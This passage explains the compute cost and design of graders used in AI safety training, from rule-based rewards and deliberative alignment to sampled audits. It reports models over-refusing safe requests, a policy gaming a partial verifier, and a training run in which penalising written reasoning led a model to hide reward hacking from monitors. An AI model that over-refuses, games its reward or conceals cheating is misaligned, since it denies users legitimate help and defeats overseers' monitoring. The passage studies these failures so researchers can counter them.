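Steps 1 to 4 happen once. Step 1 required generating about 1.46 million critiques and rewrites. Labelling took less compute because the feedback model generated no text. If each question came to 2,000 tokens, including worked examples, a feedback model with 52 billion parameters (the largest size in the paper) needed about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, about as many as 116 training steps use in the 8-billion-parameter example.

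During reinforcement learning, a preference model as large as the policy takes 2PT FLOPs per step. Anthropic needed a preference model for helpfulness anyway and trained the same network to score harmlessness, so the harmlessness signal added no compute to a rollout.

Labelling in advance also makes it practical to use a slower, more careful labeller. Bai and colleagues tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. This used extra compute once per label but added no time per rollout during the reinforcement learning that followed. But the reasoning made the labels overconfident, so they had to restrict the probabilities to between 40% and 60% to stop the policy from learning extreme responses.

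In crowdworkers' comparisons, the resulting models were more harmless than models trained on human feedback, and they hardly ever gave evasive answers. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer responses that explained an objection over evasive ones. The older models were trained on human labels collected when the instructions probably rewarded evasiveness.

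With too much training, the policy exploited the preference model. It became overly harsh and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles seemed to help, but new principles affect the reward only after the developer generates new labels with the feedback model and trains a new preference model on them.

### Rule-based rewards: a list of yes-or-no questions

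A preference model can also fail to learn the rules behind its labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report that OpenAI's first model trained on human safety labels refused every safe request in their evaluation. Only a third of the training examples for safe requests included a low-rated refusal, so the reward model hadn't learned to score such refusals low. Fixing this required editing the data, retraining the reward model and repeating the reinforcement learning.

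Mu and colleagues therefore applied the rules directly during PPO. They divided OpenAI's policy into 21 propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's request". A grader model reads the response and answers yes or no to each relevant proposition, and the software records the probability of a yes. The grader checks 15 propositions if the model should refuse briefly, 18 if it should decline with sympathy (for example, when a user mentions self-harm), and 13 if it should comply.

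The software also combines the propositions into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. In a simplified case where an ideal refusal needs an apology, a clear refusal and no judgemental language, probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.1 for those three propositions give 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.77 for the ideal class, before the software scales the classes to add up to 1. The total reward is

R = R₀ + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

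where R₀ is the score from a reward model for helpfulness, each φ is the probability of a proposition or a class, and each w is a weight. To find the weights, Mu and colleagues took pairs of responses in which the rules prefer a to b and minimised

loss = max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

which is zero once the better response scores at least 1 point higher. With so few weights, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

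The method also needed little human labour. Researchers labelled 518 responses to test and improve the grader's prompts. To fit the weights, models then wrote four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, and the grader helped check that the responses had the intended flaws. If it checked every proposition, it made roughly 380,000 gradings, more than four times as many as during reinforcement learning. Most of these were probably unnecessary, since Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts per category were enough.

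Each grading during PPO takes 2PT if the grader is as large as the policy, so 13 to 18 gradings take 26PT to 36PT, or 2.6 to 3.6 times the 10PT base. The total was still small because only safety-related prompts needed grading. The training set had 5,871 of these, and the policy saw each once, so with one response per prompt the whole run needed about 84,000 gradings. If a tenth of the rollouts in a run concern safety, grading each of those 15 times adds an average of 3PT per rollout across the whole run.

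The table compares three of OpenAI's large models. The human evaluators were researchers who knew the policy but not which model had written each response. For unsafe prompts from real conversations, the last column gives the share of responses that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled safe.

| Training data and reward | Safe responses | Safe requests answered | F1 score | Safe according to Llama Guard 2 |
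|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 85.7% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% | 98.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 95.2% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it. Rule-based rewards gave the best balance, but their lead of 1.3 points over helpfulness training is within the margin of error because the human evaluation had only 70 prompts that called for a brief refusal. The improvement on real conversations is clearer. Human labels produced the safest model, but it also refused 15% of safe requests.

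Smaller graders save compute, but with medium-sized policies they led to more refusals of safe requests, while safety stayed about the same. The largest grader judged 94% of propositions correctly and the medium one 75%. OpenAI trained the medium model with about 0.5% as much compute as the large one. If parameters and training data grow in proportion, the medium model had about a fourteenth as many parameters, so grading with it would take about a fourteenth of the arithmetic.

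OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says that the company had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4. Developers can change the rules without collecting new human preference data, although a new proposition needs a tested prompt and a new weight. The method suits rules that a grader can check one at a time. Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to subjective judgments, such as whether an essay is good.

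### Deliberative alignment: a judge with the policy text

In both methods, the policy never reads the rules and has to infer them from its rewards. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety policies. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, and then:

1. A reasoning model answers safety-related prompts with the relevant section of the policy in its instructions, so its reasoning refers to the policy.
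2. A judge, which also has the policy text, scores the answers, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
3. OpenAI removes the policy from the instructions and fine-tunes the model on the remaining text. The model learns to recall the policy and reason about it without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same judge supplying a reward.

The first three steps happen once and require no human-written or human-labelled answers. In the fourth, the judge must process the policy text along with each answer. According to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, the judge sees the prompt and the final answer during reinforcement learning, but not the reasoning.

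OpenAI hasn't published the judge's size or the length of the policy sections, so this estimate is only illustrative. It assumes a 2,000-token section and a 4,000-token response, made up of 3,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. The table gives the extra arithmetic for the 8-billion-parameter policy model if each method scored every rollout, excluding any reasoning the grader writes. The row for propositions with caching assumes 100 tokens per question.

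| Method | 8-billion-parameter grader | 70-billion-parameter grader |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model that already scores helpfulness | none | none |
| Separate preference model | 2PT | 17.5PT |
| 15 propositions, one call each | 30PT | 263PT |
| The same, with the response cached | 2.8PT | 24PT |
| Judge with the policy text, final answer only | 1.3PT | 10.9PT |
| The same, with the policy text cached | 0.3PT | 2.2PT |

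A judge with a long policy can need less arithmetic than a list of short questions, because the serving software can process the shared policy section once for many rollouts, and leaving out the reasoning removes most of the remaining text.

Deliberative alignment also makes the policy's own responses longer, because the model generates tokens to recall and apply the rules, both in training and whenever people use it. If 200 tokens of a 4,000-token response are used for this, the policy's generation, log-probability pass and update each take about 5% more arithmetic.

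OpenAI reports that o1, the first model in the series, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and answered harmless requests better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also handled kinds of prompts absent from its safety training. But o1 differed from those models in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the judge's reward contributed, or whether fine-tuning on the policy alone would have been enough.

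### Graders in 2026

Several safety-training papers from 2026 use graders that write out their reasoning. Under the prompt published in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the grader must score a response on one rubric item and quote or paraphrase its evidence. The rubric item and worked examples come before the response, so the software can cache the examples for many responses but has to process the response again for every item. Putting the response first would avoid reprocessing it, but the software would then have to process the examples again each time.

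*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score whether a model refuses malicious requests and complies with legitimate ones. It multiplies this score by a format reward, which begins with a simple pattern match. Only responses that pass the match go to a second judge, which checks for garbled or repetitive text. Responses that fail the match get zero regardless of GPT-4o's score, so a developer could run the match first and skip both judge calls for them.

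Small specialised graders are another way to save compute. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge safety and quality. The judge gets a reward of 1 when its verdict matches a synthetic label and 0 otherwise, so no one has to write examples of good reasoning. Training the judge requires a separate reinforcement-learning run, with 16 attempts at each judgement.

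### Grading a random fraction of rollouts

If a good grader needs too much compute for every rollout, a developer can use it on a random sample and rely on a cheaper score for the rest. Let s be the cheap score of a rollout, g the score that the good grader would give, and q the probability of checking. The reward is s for an unchecked rollout, and for a checked one it is

s + (g − s)/q

Dividing by q makes up for the rollouts that nobody checked. The average reward is (1 − q)s + qs + (g − s) = g, the same as if the good grader had scored every rollout.

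With q = 0.1, a cheap score of 0.8 and a good grader's score of 0.5, an unchecked rollout gets 0.8 and a checked one gets 0.8 − 0.3/0.1 = −2.2. The average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−2.2) = 0.5, as intended, but no individual rollout gets a reward near 0.5. The sampling adds a variance of

(1 − q)/q × (g − s)²

which is 9 × 0.09 = 0.81 here, or a standard deviation of 0.9.

A 70-billion-parameter judge that scores every rollout of the 8-billion-parameter policy takes 21.9PT per step. At q = 0.1 it takes 2.2PT, and if an 8-billion-parameter reward model provides the lower-compute score, that adds 2PT. The whole step then takes 14.2PT instead of 31.9PT. A lower q also makes it easier to stay within request limits on outside judges. The asynchronous version of the example produces 14 responses per second, so at q = 0.1 it would send 1.4 requests per second, below the limit of two that Zhang and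 colleagues imposed on GPT-4o.

With extra variance, training needs more rollouts to estimate an update equally well. Suppose the good grader scores half the rollouts 0 and half 1, which gives a variance of 0.25 without sampling. If the low-compute score is also 0 or 1 and is wrong on 1% of rollouts, checking a tenth of all rollouts raises the variance to 0.34, so training needs roughly 1.4 times as many. The table accounts for these extra rollouts and gives the q that minimises the total.

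| Cheap score wrong on | Rollouts needed at q = 0.1 | Arithmetic at q = 0.1 | Best q | Arithmetic at best q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of rollouts | 1.4 times | 19PT | 0.15 | 19PT |
| 5% | 2.8 times | 40PT | 0.37 | 27PT |
| 10% | 4.6 times | 65PT | 0.60 | 32PT |

Scoring every rollout with the 70-billion-parameter judge takes 32PT, so checking one rollout in ten saves compute only if the cheap score is wrong on less than about 3.5% of rollouts. At an error rate of 10%, checking a sample saves almost no compute, even at the best q. The cheap score may become less accurate during training as the policy learns to exploit it, so a developer would have to track its errors on the checked rollouts and raise q if errors become more common.

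GRPO needs a change for this to work because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes information about the size of a correction. If eight rollouts have the same low-compute score and the judge checks one and marks it down, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the judge disagreed slightly or completely. Dr. GRPO avoids this by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

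### An experiment with selective audits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, tested partial checking on a very small scale. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also included a hint that had the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so the model could earn the full reward by copying the hint.

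After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Moya and colleagues then repeated the training with audits, which check whether an accepted response is correct. The software uses the audited errors to find a change in the weights that makes such errors less likely. It removes any part of this change that would affect the acceptance rate and adds the rest to the update. Since this addition doesn't affect the acceptance rate, the probability it takes from wrong answers goes to correct ones.

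| Training | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |
| With audits of all accepted responses | 97.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses therefore gave nearly all the benefit of auditing everything. With the 70-billion-parameter judge as the auditor, this would take at most 5.5PT per step instead of 21.9PT.

The conditions were unusually favourable, though. There was one obvious way to cheat, and the model had already seen both cheating and correct answers in supervised fine-tuning. The audits were always right, whereas a language-model judge makes mistakes that a policy could also learn to exploit. Moya and colleagues didn't report a run that audited fewer than a quarter of the responses. They warn that dividing by a small probability can make the correction so noisy that a single update fails to reduce the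 errors.

Their theoretical argument applies more widely. If a verifier accepts two responses, only one of which is correct, the training record looks the same as it would if both were correct. No analysis of prompts, responses and rewards alone can therefore guarantee detecting the errors, however much compute it uses. A developer needs outside information about correctness, such as an audit or knowledge of the task that the verifier lacks.

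### Rewards for written reasoning

Some methods also apply the safety reward to the model's reasoning. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models distinguish safe from unsafe content better in their final answers than in their reasoning. Its method, SARA, has a judge reward both, to make them consistent. In the example with 3,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, the judge would process eight times as many response tokens as a judge that sees only the answer.

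A reward like this can do harm even if it needs little compute. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

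SARA's judge checks for safe reasoning rather than admissions of cheating, so it may not have the same effect. A policy could still learn to write reasoning that scores well but doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. A developer can avoid that incentive by using the reasoning grader only to monitor the run and keeping its scores out of the reward. Grading a random tenth of rollouts is enough to estimate how often a problem occurs, and the sampling adds no noise to training because the scores never enter an update.
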